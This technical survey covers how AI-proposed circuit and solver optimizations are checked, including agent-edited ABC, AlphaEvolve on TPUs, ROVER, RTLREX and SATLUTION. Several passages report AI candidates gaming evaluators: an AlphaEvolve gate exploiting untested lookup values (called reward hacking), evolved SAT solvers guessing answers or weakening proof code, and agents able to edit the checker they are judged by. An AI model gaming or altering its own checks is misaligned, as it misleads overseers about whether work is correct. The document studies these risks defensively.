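Most successful edits refined ABC's existing algorithms. The agents adjusted thresholds, added conditions to heuristics and made the mapper break ties in favour of shallower circuits. Attempts at entirely new algorithms failed more often, because of compilation errors, crashes or subtle errors in the logic. Yu and Ren conclude that agents currently do well only when guided by enough domain knowledge.

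Model use cost about $2,400, including about $1,400 for the initial study of the code. Each cycle cost $60 to $80, so the remaining $1,000 would pay for roughly 13 to 16 cycles. These figures exclude the cost of the 87 machines.

### What the check certifies

A version of ABC that passes on every benchmark has made no mistake on those circuits, but it may still contain a faulty rule that none of them triggers. In rewriting, for example, about 120 of the 222 classes of four-input functions appeared at most once in the benchmarks Mishchenko and colleagues used. If an agent added a wrong table entry for one of these classes, every benchmark might pass, and ABC would then produce a wrong result for the first circuit that contained the function.

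A designer can avoid this risk by treating the evolved ABC as an untrusted optimizer and running an equivalence check on every circuit it produces. The check may still fail to finish on a heavily optimized multiplier, and Yu and Ren do not say how their system treats an inconclusive result.

The checker is also part of the program that the agents edit. Restricting the agents to three directories gives some protection, since the SAT solvers are outside all three. But in the public ABC repository, the directory assigned to the logic minimization agent, src/base/abci, contains abcVerify.c, which runs the comparison behind cec, and abcMiter.c, which builds its miters. Yu and Ren report no case of an agent changing the checker, but even an accidental change could do harm. If an edit made the miter builder drop an output, for example, the checker could report two circuits as equal without comparing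 that output. Yu and Ren do not specify whether the check runs in the newly compiled program or in an untouched copy. Using an untouched copy, or a checker from another group, would remove this risk with little extra effort.

The check also covers only changes to combinational logic. Many benchmarks contain registers, which store values from one clock cycle to the next. The checker treats each register's output as an input to the circuit and the value entering each register as an output. If two versions agree on all outputs for one clock cycle, starting from any stored values, they agree in every later cycle. This works only when both versions have corresponding registers. Retiming, which moves registers across gates to shorten the slowest path, breaks the correspondence, so agents could not use this check to develop that type of optimization. Yu and Ren exclude retiming and all other changes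 to sequential behaviour.

Certifying a step for all circuits requires an argument about its source code. Zhu (2026), in *Rethinking Logic Optimization Operators*, used language-model agents to find such arguments. The agents read fixed versions of ABC and mockturtle and drafted narrow claims, for example that two scripts always return the same circuit, or that a step cannot change anything under a certain condition. Other agents were told to refute each claim, and Zhu made the final decision. One script, for example, discards the result of one of its rewriting steps, so that step has no effect. Using findings like this, Zhu cut a published menu of 40 scripts to 31. For any input circuit, running each of the 31 once gives the same Pareto front of size and depth as running all 40.

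Zhu also added two conditions to ABC's orchestration command that skip rewriting or refactoring at gates where the source code shows that the attempt cannot succeed. These conditions lose no improvements, whereas CMO's formula only predicts which gates are not worth trying and sometimes loses one. The outputs were bit-identical on all 66 test circuits, and the run time fell by 11%. Another version, TACO, also changes how the command chooses between steps. On 16 circuits it ran 2.6 times as fast and produced 1.0% fewer gates and 3.2% fewer levels on average, although one circuit grew by 1.2%.

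These arguments are less certain than a theorem checked by ACL2, because programs check only the claims with finitely many cases. Agents and Zhu reviewed the rest. The reviews refuted or narrowed some draft claims and rejected a faulty implementation of one skip condition. Each claim also applies only to the exact source code that the agents read, so an edit like the ones Yu and Ren's agents make would invalidate any claim that depends on the edited code. Zhu still ran an equivalence check on every circuit the optimizer produced.

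## Rewriting hardware source code with AlphaEvolve and other systems

Yu and Ren's agents rewrote the program that optimizes circuits. Engineers more often rewrite the circuit's own source code, its RTL description. Some savings are hard to find without changing the RTL. Suppose a circuit outputs a × b when a control bit is 1 and c × d when it is 0. The obvious Verilog uses two multipliers to compute both products, then selects one. Selecting the operands before multiplying removes one multiplier and adds one selector. A synthesis step that replaces a few gates at a time is unlikely to make this change, because it would have to remove a whole multiplier at once.

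Language models and rule-based programs can both propose such edits. The checks on their proposals range from formal proof to a set of tests.

### AlphaEvolve and the TPU

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's general system for improving code with language models. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. The system then picks earlier versions from a database, shows them and their scores to a language model, and applies the edit it returns. It scores the new version, stores it if it looks promising, and repeats. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) used two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one to generate many suggestions and a larger one to generate occasional, better suggestions.

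Google tried AlphaEvolve on a highly optimized Verilog circuit in the matrix multiplication unit of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which are AI accelerators. The goal was to reduce area and power without changing the circuit's function. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. In the announcement of 14 May, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that the proposal must pass "robust verification methods" and that Google had integrated the change into an upcoming TPU.

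In a hypothetical circuit that adds two products of unsigned 8-bit numbers, each product is at most 65,025, so the sum is at most 130,050 and fits in 17 bits. If an engineer has allotted 18 bits, the top bit is always 0 and can be removed. Removing a second bit would make the result wrong whenever the sum exceeds 65,535. The sum stays below that limit when all four operands are 181 or less, so tests using only such small numbers would miss the error.

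A synthesis tool would also remove the 18th bit, because the top column adds two constant zeros and a carry that is always 0. Similarly, Novikov and colleagues report that downstream synthesis tools at Google independently found AlphaEvolve's saving, so the finished chip would probably have been about as small without the rewrite. They see the benefit in making the improvement earlier, in source code that engineers can read. They also report that TPU designers validated the rewrite for correctness, but do not name the method.

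A year later, in an update of 7 May, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind described a larger role for the system, calling it a "regular tool" for optimizing the next generation of TPUs. In the update, Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, described a proposed circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chips. This hardly fits the simple rewrite of 2025, so he may have meant a later circuit, but Google has not clarified this. Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve to businesses, also credits it with discovering "more efficient arithmetic circuits".

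Google has not published the circuits, how it checked them, or the measured gain in area or power, though it has given figures for other uses of AlphaEvolve, such as a 23% speed-up of a matrix multiplication program. The announcements are therefore good evidence that a language model's edit entered a commercial chip design, but weak evidence that the edit improved the chip.

### Storing many equal expressions at once

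A program can also rewrite RTL with a fixed list of rules, but then the order of the rules matters. *ROVER* (Coward, Drane and Constantinides, 2024) gives the example (x × 2) >> 1, where >> 1 shifts a number one place to the right, halving it. One rule turns x × 2 into x << 1, a shift to the left. Another turns (x << 1) >> 1 into x, which needs no gates. A third turns x × 2 into x + x. If a program applies the third rule first, it gets (x + x) >> 1 and can't simplify it further, because the first rule needs x × 2.

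An e-graph (equivalence graph) avoids this by keeping every version. It groups equal expressions into classes, and each operator takes whole classes as its inputs. Applying a rule adds the new expression to the old one's class. In the example, x × 2, x << 1 and x + x end up in one class, and the complete expression ends up in the same class as x. If an operation has ten inputs and each input has three forms, the graph stores only 30 forms to represent 3^10 = 59,049 expressions. BoolE, which recovers lost adders from optimized multipliers, uses the same idea.

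ROVER, developed at Intel and Imperial College London, applies e-graphs to RTL. Its rewrite rules come from Intel's circuit designers, earlier research and the documentation of synthesis tools. When the rules add nothing new, or the graph reaches a limit, ROVER estimates the number of two-input gates each operator needs. A solver then picks the combination with the smallest total, counting each shared expression only once.

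Most of the rules hold only for certain bit widths. In ordinary arithmetic, (a + b) + c can be rewritten as a + (b + c). But suppose a, b and c are the 8-bit numbers 200, 100 and 10, and the circuit keeps only eight bits of the first sum. The first sum is then 300 − 256 = 44 and the result is 54, while the rewritten version gives 200 + 110 = 310. The rule is safe if the first sum has nine bits, or if the final result has only eight, because 310 − 256 is also 54.

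Working out such conditions by hand is tedious and error-prone, so ROVER learns them. For each rule it tries every combination of widths from 1 to 8 and of signed and unsigned numbers, and a commercial equivalence checker tests whether the two sides agree. A version of the addition rule with three widths and two sign settings takes 8³ × 2² = 2,048 checks. ROVER then fits a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions such as whether one width is smaller than another, and adds levels until the tree reproduces all the checker's results. This version needs four levels, and the general version needs nine.

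The tree is exact for widths up to 8, but real circuits are wider, and ROVER assumes that the learned condition still holds for them. One false condition could put a wrong expression into the e-graph, and then no circuit from that graph could be trusted. Coward and colleagues saw no such failure, but they still check every finished circuit against the original with the commercial checker.

### A chain of small proofs

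For two of the nine test circuits, the checker could not determine whether the original and final versions were equivalent, even after several hours. Both contain multiplications, which also make netlists hard to check. ROVER can split the proof into steps because an e-graph records which rule made two expressions equal. It extracts a sequence of versions from the original circuit to the final one, each one rewrite away from the previous version, and writes them as Verilog. The checker proves each consecutive pair equal, with a hint about which signal changed. Some sequences have hundreds of steps, but for the two difficult circuits, checking the whole sequence took seconds. If a learned condition were wrong, the proof would fail at the step that used it, so an engineer would know which rule to correct.

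The table gives the area of the nine circuits in a 5-nanometre process, each pair at the shortest delay that both versions can meet.

| Circuit | Original (µm²) | ROVER (µm²) | Change | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel media kernel | 167.3 | 84.2 | −50% | two final adders instead of four |
| Intel weight calculation | 75.3 | 57.8 | −23% | three multipliers instead of five |
| Signal filter | 552.6 | 428.6 | −22% | different choice of additions to merge |
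| Audio decoder | 41.8 | 38.0 | −9% | merged additions |
| Multiply-add with shift | 83.7 | 68.6 | −18% | shift moved to simplify the additions |
| Multiplication with shift | 240.1 | 88.8 | −63% | smaller multiplier |
| 3x, 7x and 21x | 36.6 | 51.4 | +40% | results built from each other |
| 5x and 93x | 38.2 | 53.6 | +40% | results built from each other |
| 7x, 19x and 31x | 53.3 | 54.1 | +2% | almost none |

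In the media kernel, the synthesis tool missed a chance to merge additions. A tool can feed several additions into one compressor tree and finish with a single adder, but only if no intermediate addition loses a carry. The kernel calculates 256 − b for an 8-bit b and stores the result in nine bits, where it always fits. The tool allowed for a possible overflow, however, and kept the additions separate. After ROVER rewrote the expression, the tool merged them. According to Coward and colleagues, the result is comparable to what an expert at Intel had achieved by hand.

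The two circuits grew by 40% because the cost estimate counts gates and ignores delay. ROVER uses fewer adders by computing 21x from 3x, so 21x has to wait for 3x. When the delay limit is tight, the synthesis tool has to use larger gates to meet it. When area was limited instead of delay, ROVER's versions of these two circuits were 28% and 21% faster.

Small differences in the table mean little, because in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, source code changes that should not matter, such as renaming a variable, changed the synthesized area by up to 15%. The audio decoder's 9% is within that range, but the reductions of 50% and 63% are far outside it.

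ROVER can also tailor one design to different input widths. For a small filter with inputs from 4 to 64 bits, it chose among three structures depending on the width. The area fell by 15% on average and by up to 30%, although it rose at 4 and 8 bits because of the same noise.

### OptiMult and the inside of a multiplier

ROVER treats a multiplier as one operator and leaves its internal design to the synthesis tool. *Multiplier Optimization via E-Graph Rewriting* (Wanna, Coward and colleagues, 2023) presents OptiMult, which uses e-graphs to optimize that internal design. Its rules first place full and half adders among the partial products, then replace the adders with gates and simplify the resulting formulas.

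The 3-bit squarer, which multiplies a number p₂p₁p₀ by itself, shows how a few rules combine. Column 1 contains the partial products p₁p₀ and p₀p₁, which are always equal. Two equal bits in one column add up to one bit in the next, so column 1 becomes 0 and p₁p₀ moves to column 2. Column 2 also contains p₁p₁, which equals p₁, and the equal pair p₂p₀ and p₀p₂, which becomes one bit in column 3. Column 2 is left with p₁ + p₁p₀. Its sum bit is p₁ XOR p₁p₀, which one of OptiMult's rules simplifies to p₁ AND NOT p₀, requiring one AND gate and an inverter. The other columns shrink in the same way.

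The table compares the shortest delays, in picoseconds, reached by OptiMult's circuits and by those a commercial synthesis tool builds from a plain multiplication operator. Wanna and colleagues checked every circuit with a commercial equivalence checker. Testing every input combination would have been just as conclusive, because these circuits have at most ten inputs.

| Width | Squarer, synthesis tool | Squarer, OptiMult | Multiplier, synthesis tool | Multiplier, OptiMult |
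|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 9.5 | 9.5 | 38.6 | 35.3 |
| 4 bits | 13.4 | 13.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| 5 bits | 54.6 | 29.3 | 91.5 | 89.3 |
| 6 bits | 71.9 | 51.2 | | |
| 8 bits | 93.6 | 73.8 | | |

The largest gain, 46% for the 5-bit squarer, is partly due to the synthesis tool, whose own squarer is four times as slow at 5 bits as at 4. For general multipliers, the gain falls from 9% at 3 bits to 2% at 5 bits, and the 5-bit circuit can be up to 45% larger than the tool's. The number of equivalent gate-level circuits grows exponentially with the width, and at 5 bits the e-graph becomes too large for OptiMult to search well. OptiMult handles the 8-bit squarer only by splitting it into smaller pieces that it has already optimized. The learned compressor trees described earlier go up to 64 bits because the programs that design them treat each adder as a single unit.

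### Recovering source code from a netlist

The source code of old designs and bought-in components is often lost, leaving only a netlist or a truth table. Engineers cannot apply RTL rules to such a circuit without first reconstructing its RTL. In *RTLREX*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to do this. Their group includes members of the team that used AI agents to interpret truth tables for the 2026 IWLS contest.

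The model has tools that simulate the circuit, trace which inputs affect which outputs, and fit arithmetic formulas to the observations. It writes Verilog, and separate checkers compare it with the original circuit and return "equivalent", "not equivalent" or "unknown". A timeout or a disagreement between two checking engines counts as unknown. After a failure, the model can use the counterexample or request more measurements. In one netlist, a sum of 511 contributed 511 to the result, but a sum of 512 contributed −512. The original circuit was storing the sum as a signed 10-bit number, whose largest value is 511. The model corrected the width and sign in its Verilog, and the new version passed.

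When a direct check is inconclusive, RTLREX composes smaller proofs. For example, one netlist has 91,584 gates and adds up 13 products. The agent built an intermediate circuit with the same multipliers but a simpler structure for the final addition. An ordinary equivalence checker could prove the netlist equivalent to the intermediate circuit because they share most of their gates. The algebraic method for multipliers then proved the intermediate circuit equivalent to the Verilog. RTLREX can also prove that an internal signal equals some expression, replace it in both circuits with a new free input, and compare what remains.

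Direct equivalence checking proved 15 of the 30 netlists in a 2022 contest set, algebra proved six, and a combination of the two proved the other nine. The standard procedure with fixed time limits settled only 18, so the other 12 needed extra work tailored to the proof. An earlier tool, WolFEx, reports success on 26 of the 30. Tang and colleagues point out that it does so whenever its checker finds no counterexample within the time limit, so a hard multiplication could count as proved just because time ran out.

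The group also ran RTLREX on the 100 truth tables of the 2026 contest and compared it with the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using only general tools. Both had ten minutes per table and the same final check, which covers every input.

| Outcome | RTLREX | Model with general tools |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the whole table | 100 | 81 |
| of these, written as word-level operations | 80 | 74 |
| Differs from the table | 0 | 1 |
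| Unknown | 0 | 1 |
| No Verilog produced | 0 | 17 |

The model alone rarely delivered a wrong circuit. Most of its failures were timeouts. It reached the ten-minute limit on 51 tables, compared with one for RTLREX. The perfect score may not carry over to new circuits. The researchers say the tools contain no stored answers, but the same team had already worked out what most of these tables compute, and its tools recognise number formats that appear in them.

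The recovered code is far easier to read but gives only slightly better circuits. On the 29 netlists where synthesis finished for both versions, area and delay each fell by 1.2% on average. Three circuits shrank by more than 40%, while 15 of the 29 grew. A short formula can require a large circuit, and the original netlists had already been optimized. RTLREX is therefore mainly useful for explaining old circuits, and the equivalence proof matters because a plausible explanation that is wrong on a few inputs would mislead engineers.

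### Candidates judged by tests

*EvolVE* (Hsin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) writes Verilog from an English description, so there may be no trusted circuit to compare with at the start. It scores each candidate by the fraction of test cases it passes. When the aim is a better circuit, a candidate that fails any test receives a large penalty, and one that passes them all scores −(area × latency) divided by a constant, where latency is the time the design takes to finish its task.

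EvolVE's designs passed all the tests for 98.1% of the tasks in one standard problem set and 92% in another. On harder problems from a Taiwanese chip design contest, its designs had a product of power, delay and area 17% lower on average than contestants' designs, and 66% lower for a data compression circuit. These gains are larger than most adder and multiplier projects report, but nobody has proved that the circuits are correct on untested inputs.

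As with the edits to ABC, a wrong circuit can score better than a correct one. For example, the 16-bit version of the invented sum is smaller than the correct one and passes every test whose operands are 181 or less. Hsin and colleagues try to prevent this with a program that sorts a design's signals by role and generates high-coverage test inputs. They also found that some reference designs and problem descriptions in one of the standard sets were inconsistent, and they prepared a corrected version. An equivalence proof would not have helped there, because it would only have shown that a circuit matched a faulty reference.

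Combinational equivalence checking does not fit many of these tasks, because a faster design may finish in fewer clock cycles, and its registers then no longer correspond to those of the slower one.

In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to software. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, but requires a hundred or more times as much computation. AlphaEvolve rewrote the kernels, the short programs that do the main calculations on a TPU. The evaluator compiled each candidate and tested it on random inputs. In some tests it encrypted numbers, ran the candidate on them, decrypted the result and compared it with the expected answer. Only candidates that passed were scored, by their speed on a real TPU.

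Within 24 hours on 100 TPUs, the search made a central operation of one encryption scheme 2.5 times as fast, reducing its running time from 10 milliseconds to 4. Two operations of another scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The largest single improvement came from removing a conversion to 8-bit integers. The conversion was unnecessary because the values always lie between 0 and 255, and the 16-bit floating-point format already in use represents them all exactly. Like removing bits from a circuit, this edit is correct only because the possible values are limited.

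When Gorantala and colleagues tried to evolve an AND gate for encrypted bits, their evaluator at first did not test every value of the three-input lookup table behind the gate. A candidate could therefore score well while mishandling the untested values, which the researchers call reward hacking. They extended the evaluator to test every value, which takes little compute for three bits but is impossible for the large encrypted numbers that the kernels process.

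A person therefore reviews the best program before it enters the library. Novikov and colleagues had done much the same when AlphaEvolve edited low-level code for attention, the central operation of most language models. They tested each edit on random inputs during the search, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. The main part of that version ran 32% faster. An automatic equivalence check could replace such reviews, but Gorantala and colleagues call this "currently an unsolved research problem" for the encryption kernels.

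## Checking the checker with machine-readable proofs

An equivalence checker is often a large program and can contain mistakes. A false counterexample is easy to expose, but if the checker wrongly reports that two circuits are equivalent, a faulty circuit gets accepted. To guard against this, a SAT solver can write a proof whenever it returns "unsatisfiable", and a much smaller program can check that proof.

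### A proof of two lines

Consider these four clauses:

1. x OR y
2. x OR NOT y
3. NOT x OR y
4. NOT x OR NOT y

Each of the four ways to set x and y violates one clause, so the formula has no solution. In the first section, the second case of the comparison between the two carry circuits ends with the same clauses, with a and b in place of x and y. Clause 1 holds there because a OR b is 1, clauses 2 and 3 because a XOR b is 0, and clause 4 because ab is 0.

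Iser and Schreiber (2025), in *Practical SAT Solving*, describe a proof of unsatisfiability as a sequence of clauses that ends with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. The proof here needs only two clauses, which the table gives in two common file formats.

| New clause | DRAT | LRAT | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: x | 1 0 | 5 1 0 1 2 0 | assumes x = 0; clause 1 forces y = 1; clause 2 fails |
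| 6: empty | 0 | 6 0 5 3 4 0 | clause 5 forces x = 1; clause 3 forces y = 1; clause 4 fails |

To check a new clause, the checker assumes that it is false and sets every variable that some clause then forces, without guessing any values. If this makes a clause false, the new clause must hold in every solution, and the checker adds it to the list. If no clause becomes false, it rejects the line.

If clause 4 were missing, the formula would have a solution, x = y = 1, but a faulty solver might still submit the same two lines. The first line would still pass. On the second, the checker would set x = 1 and y = 1, find no broken clause, and reject the proof.

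In both formats, numbers stand for variables, a minus sign means NOT, and 0 ends a list. DRAT (deletion, resolution asymmetric tautology) gives only the clauses. LRAT also numbers each clause and adds hints, which list the numbers of the clauses the checker needs, in order. Without hints, the checker has to search the whole formula for forced values. Solvers may also delete clauses they no longer need and add clauses that don't follow from the formula but can't make a solvable formula unsolvable, such as those that define a new variable.

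Each step is easy to check, but there can be very many, because a solver adds a clause after almost every failed attempt. For a hard miter, the proof can be far larger than the circuits.

### Solvers rewritten by language models

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) relied on such proofs when they used language-model agents to rewrite whole SAT solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, preceded the agents that edited ABC. It started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition and a rulebook that the researchers wrote. One Claude model planned each change and another edited the C and C++ code. The rules required a DRAT proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer and banned tricks aimed at particular formulas. The system added rules after each cycle to prevent the mistakes that had just occurred.

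A new solver had to pass two stages before the system measured its speed. In the first, the system compiled the solver and ran it on 115 very small formulas to catch crashes and obviously wrong answers. In the second, it ran the solver on past competition formulas with known answers. A program tested the assignment behind each "satisfiable" answer on the formula, and an external checker verified the proof behind each "unsatisfiable" one. Solvers that passed then ran on all 400 formulas of the 2024 competition, spread over 800 machines. The researchers had at first checked answers only at the end of this full run, which wasted at least an hour and a half on every faulty solver.

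After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues compared the best evolved solvers with the leading entries of the 2025 SAT competition on its 400 formulas, which the agents had never used. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) gives the official counts.

| Solver | Solved on Yu and colleagues' machines | Solved in the official competition |
|---|---|---|
| Best three SATLUTION solvers | 347, 345 and 344 | did not compete |
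| AE-Kissat-MAB, winner | 334 | 327 |
| Kissat-public, second place | 331 | 321 |

The gap between the winner and the best evolved solver is 13 formulas, about 3% of the set and more than four times the gap between the two human entries. If the researchers picked the three solvers by their 2025 results, the comparison makes them look slightly better than they are. It is still good evidence that the improvements carry over to new formulas. Yu and Ren did not report such a test for the evolved ABC.

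Along the way, 11 versions crashed on some of the 400 formulas, four failed the checks on answers or proofs, and nine became much slower. In an earlier trial of 20 cycles without the initial rulebook, seven versions failed and eight became much worse. Some of those edits made the solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable, and others weakened the code that writes proofs. As with the edits to ABC, a mistake can raise the score. A solver that answered "unsatisfiable" for every formula that looked hard would appear to solve more formulas in less time than any correct solver, and an equivalence checker built on it would accept wrong multipliers.

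SATLUTION was also less autonomous than the paper's title suggests. When it ran without supervision, the agents often got stuck on wrong answers and memory errors, so people stepped in. In later stages, people also chose the main ideas. The researchers built the two-stage verifier and the speed tests by hand before the first cycle. They estimate the total cost at under $20,000, including about $1,900 for the language models.

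An evolved solver, like an evolved version of ABC, may still contain a bug that none of the test formulas triggers. But the solver writes a new proof on every run, so checking that proof protects against a false "unsatisfiable" on that formula. In 2026 the SAT Competition put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate sub-tracks. According to its *Competition Tracks*, they follow the same rules as other entries, including the rule on proofs, but cannot win the regular prizes.

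### Verified proof checkers

With a machine-readable proof, users need to trust the proof checker instead of the solver. Testing the solver harder is a weak alternative, and *Efficient and Verified Checking of Unsatisfiability Proofs* (Heule, Hunt and Wetzler, 2013) shows why with examples. Even competition winners had shown discrepancies in their results, and one version of gcc had compiled some solvers incorrectly, so a solver with flawless source code could still give wrong answers. A proof checker is small enough for researchers to prove it correct with a theorem prover.

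The main track of the SAT Competition has required proofs since 2016 (Biere, Froleyks and Preiner, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, 2025). In 2025 entrants chose among three formally verified checkers: cake_lpr, GRAT and CakePB. CakePB accepts proofs that use inequalities over 0-1 variables as well as clauses. Each checker depends on an unverified program, which SAT Competition's *Output Format* names as dpr-trim, gratgen or veripb, to prepare the solver's proof. For a DRAT proof, this program removes unneeded clauses and adds hints. Nobody has to trust it, as *Certifying SAT Proofs* points out, because the verified checker tests the prepared proof against the original formula, and a wrong hint makes the proof fail.

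Tan, Heule and Myreen verified cake_lpr with the theorem prover HOL4 and CakeML, a programming language that has a verified compiler. The verified compiler removes the kind of risk that gcc posed.

*Certifying SAT Proofs* also shows how to make a verified program fast. The developers repeatedly rewrote a checker's slowest functions and used ACL2, the theorem prover that Arm uses for multipliers, to prove each new version equivalent to the old one. The time to check one large proof fell from 5,342 seconds to 260.

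The 2025 competition allowed 5,000 seconds for solving and 45,000 for checking, and a formula counted as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. Solvers can avoid the preparation by writing hints themselves. In *Happy Ending* (2024), a computer proof of a geometry theorem, the solver CaDiCaL sent its LRAT proof directly to cake_lpr, which checked it while the solver ran. This added little time and avoided storing huge files.

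### Certificates for circuits with registers

A model checker proves that a circuit with registers never reaches a bad state, however long it runs. Engineers can use one when combinational checking fails because the two circuits' registers do not correspond. The certificate for such a proof is usually an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and, whenever it holds in one clock cycle, also holds in the next.

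*Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (Seufert and Scholl, 2026) gives an example from retiming. In the original circuit, two registers a and b feed an AND gate. The retimed circuit has a single register c after the gate. The invariant is c = a AND b. It holds at the start if the designer sets c's initial value correctly, and it holds in each later cycle because c receives the AND of the values that a and b receive. Whenever the invariant holds, the circuits' outputs agree. A SAT solver can confirm these three facts by checking one or two cycles, and together they show that the outputs agree in runs of any length.

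The Hardware Model Checking Competition made certificates mandatory in 2024 for its main contest on gate-level circuits. For a safe design, a model checker had to supply a "witness circuit" with an inductive property, and the tool Certifaiger ran five SAT checks on it to show that the original circuit was safe. For an unsafe design, the certificate was an input sequence that reaches a bad state.

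*Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers tested the entrants on thousands of randomly generated circuits before the contest, and every program at first produced some invalid certificates. Developers fixed most of these bugs, but 44 of the 1,536 certificates in the contest were still wrong. Eight of these were counterexamples for designs that other programs had proved safe.

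ABC had dominated the contest since 2008 but could not enter in 2024 because it writes no certificates, so Froleyks and colleagues ran its 2020 version against the 2024 winner, ric3, on the same machines. On 324 circuits from 2020, ABC solved 261 and ric3 solved 297, or 296 when checking the certificate also had to fit within the one-hour limit. The comparison is conservative only if ABC has improved little since 2020, but it shows that a program can write certificates and still be very fast.

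In 2025 the organizers ran an ABC-based program outside the ranking. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in slides also titled *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, report that it solved 255 of 330 circuits, but only 80 answers had a valid certificate. It gave no certificate for any of the 167 designs it classified as safe, and eight of its 88 counterexamples failed the check. Those eight verdicts may still have been right, since a program can find a real bug but record the input sequence incorrectly.

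### Proofs from many solvers at once

The largest SAT solvers run hundreds or thousands of copies in parallel and exchange the clauses they learn. Schreiber (2024), in *Trusted Scalable SAT w/ on-the-fly LRAT*, notes that a single flipped bit in a shared clause can lead to a wrong result. To prevent this, a checker runs next to each solver and checks every new clause immediately. It adds a cryptographic signature to each clause before the clause goes to other machines, so the checkers there can accept it without repeating the work. In experiments on up to 2,432 processor cores, the median overhead was at most 42% compared with solving without checks.

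Those checkers were fast but had not been proven correct. A paper presented at FMCAD in September gave a correctness proof that covers the checker program and an abstract model of how solvers share clauses. SAtRes, Schreiber's group, calls the result the first scalable SAT solver with formally certified "unsatisfiable" answers.

| Setting | Time for checking |
|---|---|
| SAT Competition 2025, main track | about the same as solving, but much less for LRAT |
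| Model checking 2024, ric3 | 34% on top of solving |
| Model checking 2024, other programs | 2% to 66% on top of solving |
| Model checking 2025, gate-level circuits | 33 hours, against 900 hours of solving |
| Verified distributed checking, 2026 | under 20% on top of unverified checking |

The rows have different baselines. Most of the 900 hours come from runs that reached the one-hour limit without an answer, so the 2024 percentages are a better guide. The last row compares two kinds of checking, and the full overhead over plain solving may be closer to 70% if the earlier figure of 42% still applies.

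The method also leaves no proof file for someone else to check later. PalRUP, a format from the same group, lets many machines write and check a stored proof in parallel. At the 2026 SAT Competition, the group's version with real-time checking performed much worse than its fastest version, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). The two versions also used different underlying solvers, so checking may explain only part of the difference.

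### What the proof leaves out

A DRAT proof shows that a list of clauses has no solution, but not that the clauses describe the right circuits. For example, the wrong carry c(a OR b) differs from the correct one only on the input 110. If a bug in translating the circuits to clauses added (NOT a OR NOT b), it would rule out that input and make the miter unsatisfiable. A solver could then produce a valid proof even though the circuit is wrong. Leaving out a clause is less dangerous, because it can only add solutions and so produce a false counterexample. The translation code is simple enough for a person to review.

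The checker must also read the formula correctly. In *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking*, Lammich included this step in his proof, verifying his checker against a formal grammar of the input file format, down to the low-level code that the compiler turns into machine instructions. The formula itself comes from an earlier program that reads the netlist and, if the reference circuit is source code, the Verilog. An equivalence checker that shares its Verilog reader with the synthesis tool could misread the source in the same way and miss the error.

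Equivalence checkers also rely on steps that may leave no proof. In SAT sweeping, each merge depends on the result of a separate small check. A solver that works on clauses can record the equality of two signals u and v as two proof lines, (NOT u OR v) and (u OR NOT v). A checker that combines several engines or restructures the circuits first would need to connect all the steps into one certificate. Seufert and Scholl describe this difficulty for circuits with registers, where common tools rely on their own restructuring and on "error-prone orchestration" of several engines. Their checker produces a certificate for the original pair of circuits, even when it retimes them first, and they report that it remains competitive with ABC's.

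Algebraic proofs about multipliers use polynomials, so a clause checker cannot read them, but other proof formats exist. The *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026) include a method for producing proofs about equations over finite fields that the programs Pacheck and Lean can check.

In the model checking contests, Certifaiger itself is unverified, and it relies on the solver Kissat's results for its five SAT queries. Froleyks and colleagues name a fully verified checker as a goal.

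### Known bugs and commercial checkers

Researchers have found many bugs in synthesis tools by generating unusual Verilog and comparing the results. *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) reports 18 valid bugs in three months. One was in Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, which could treat a zero-width signal as unknown where simulation might treat it as 0. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) lists cases where Vivado, AMD's commercial tool, turned nested comparisons or bit selections into circuits that did not match the source. *SynFuzz* (2025) describes an encryption circuit whose netlist produced no encrypted output for any input. Many other reports, including those in *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025), concern crashes, which waste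 time but cannot pass a wrong circuit on to the next stage.

False alarms from equivalence tools are easier to find in the published record than false acceptances. RevSCA-2.0 and AMulet sometimes reported correct multipliers as faulty, and model checkers produced counterexamples that did not work. This is weak evidence that false acceptances are rare, because an engineer has nothing to investigate when a tool wrongly accepts a circuit.

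Companies publish little about how their equivalence checkers work, so it is hard to tell whether any of these checkers writes a certificate that an independent program can check. Seufert and Scholl know of no dedicated equivalence checker with certificates besides their own, and the commercial checks in earlier sections produced only a verdict. Designers therefore probably still have to trust the vendor's program or run a second checker that shares no code with it.

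For adders and other circuits that a SAT solver can handle, a designer can avoid this by translating the miter into clauses with a short program, running any solver that writes proofs, and checking the result with cake_lpr. The method fails on large optimized multipliers because SAT solving alone cannot finish the proof.

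## Why the check works in these cases, and what it leaves open

Few projects that propose new circuits produce a machine-readable proof. The table lists what ten of these projects rely on and where an error could still go undetected.

| System | What proposes | Reference | Source of the guarantee | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixRL | reinforcement learning agent | addition | the search space: every legal graph adds | the netlist generator or the synthesis tool |
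| PrefixAgent | language model with search tools | addition | a proof by ABC | a bug in ABC |
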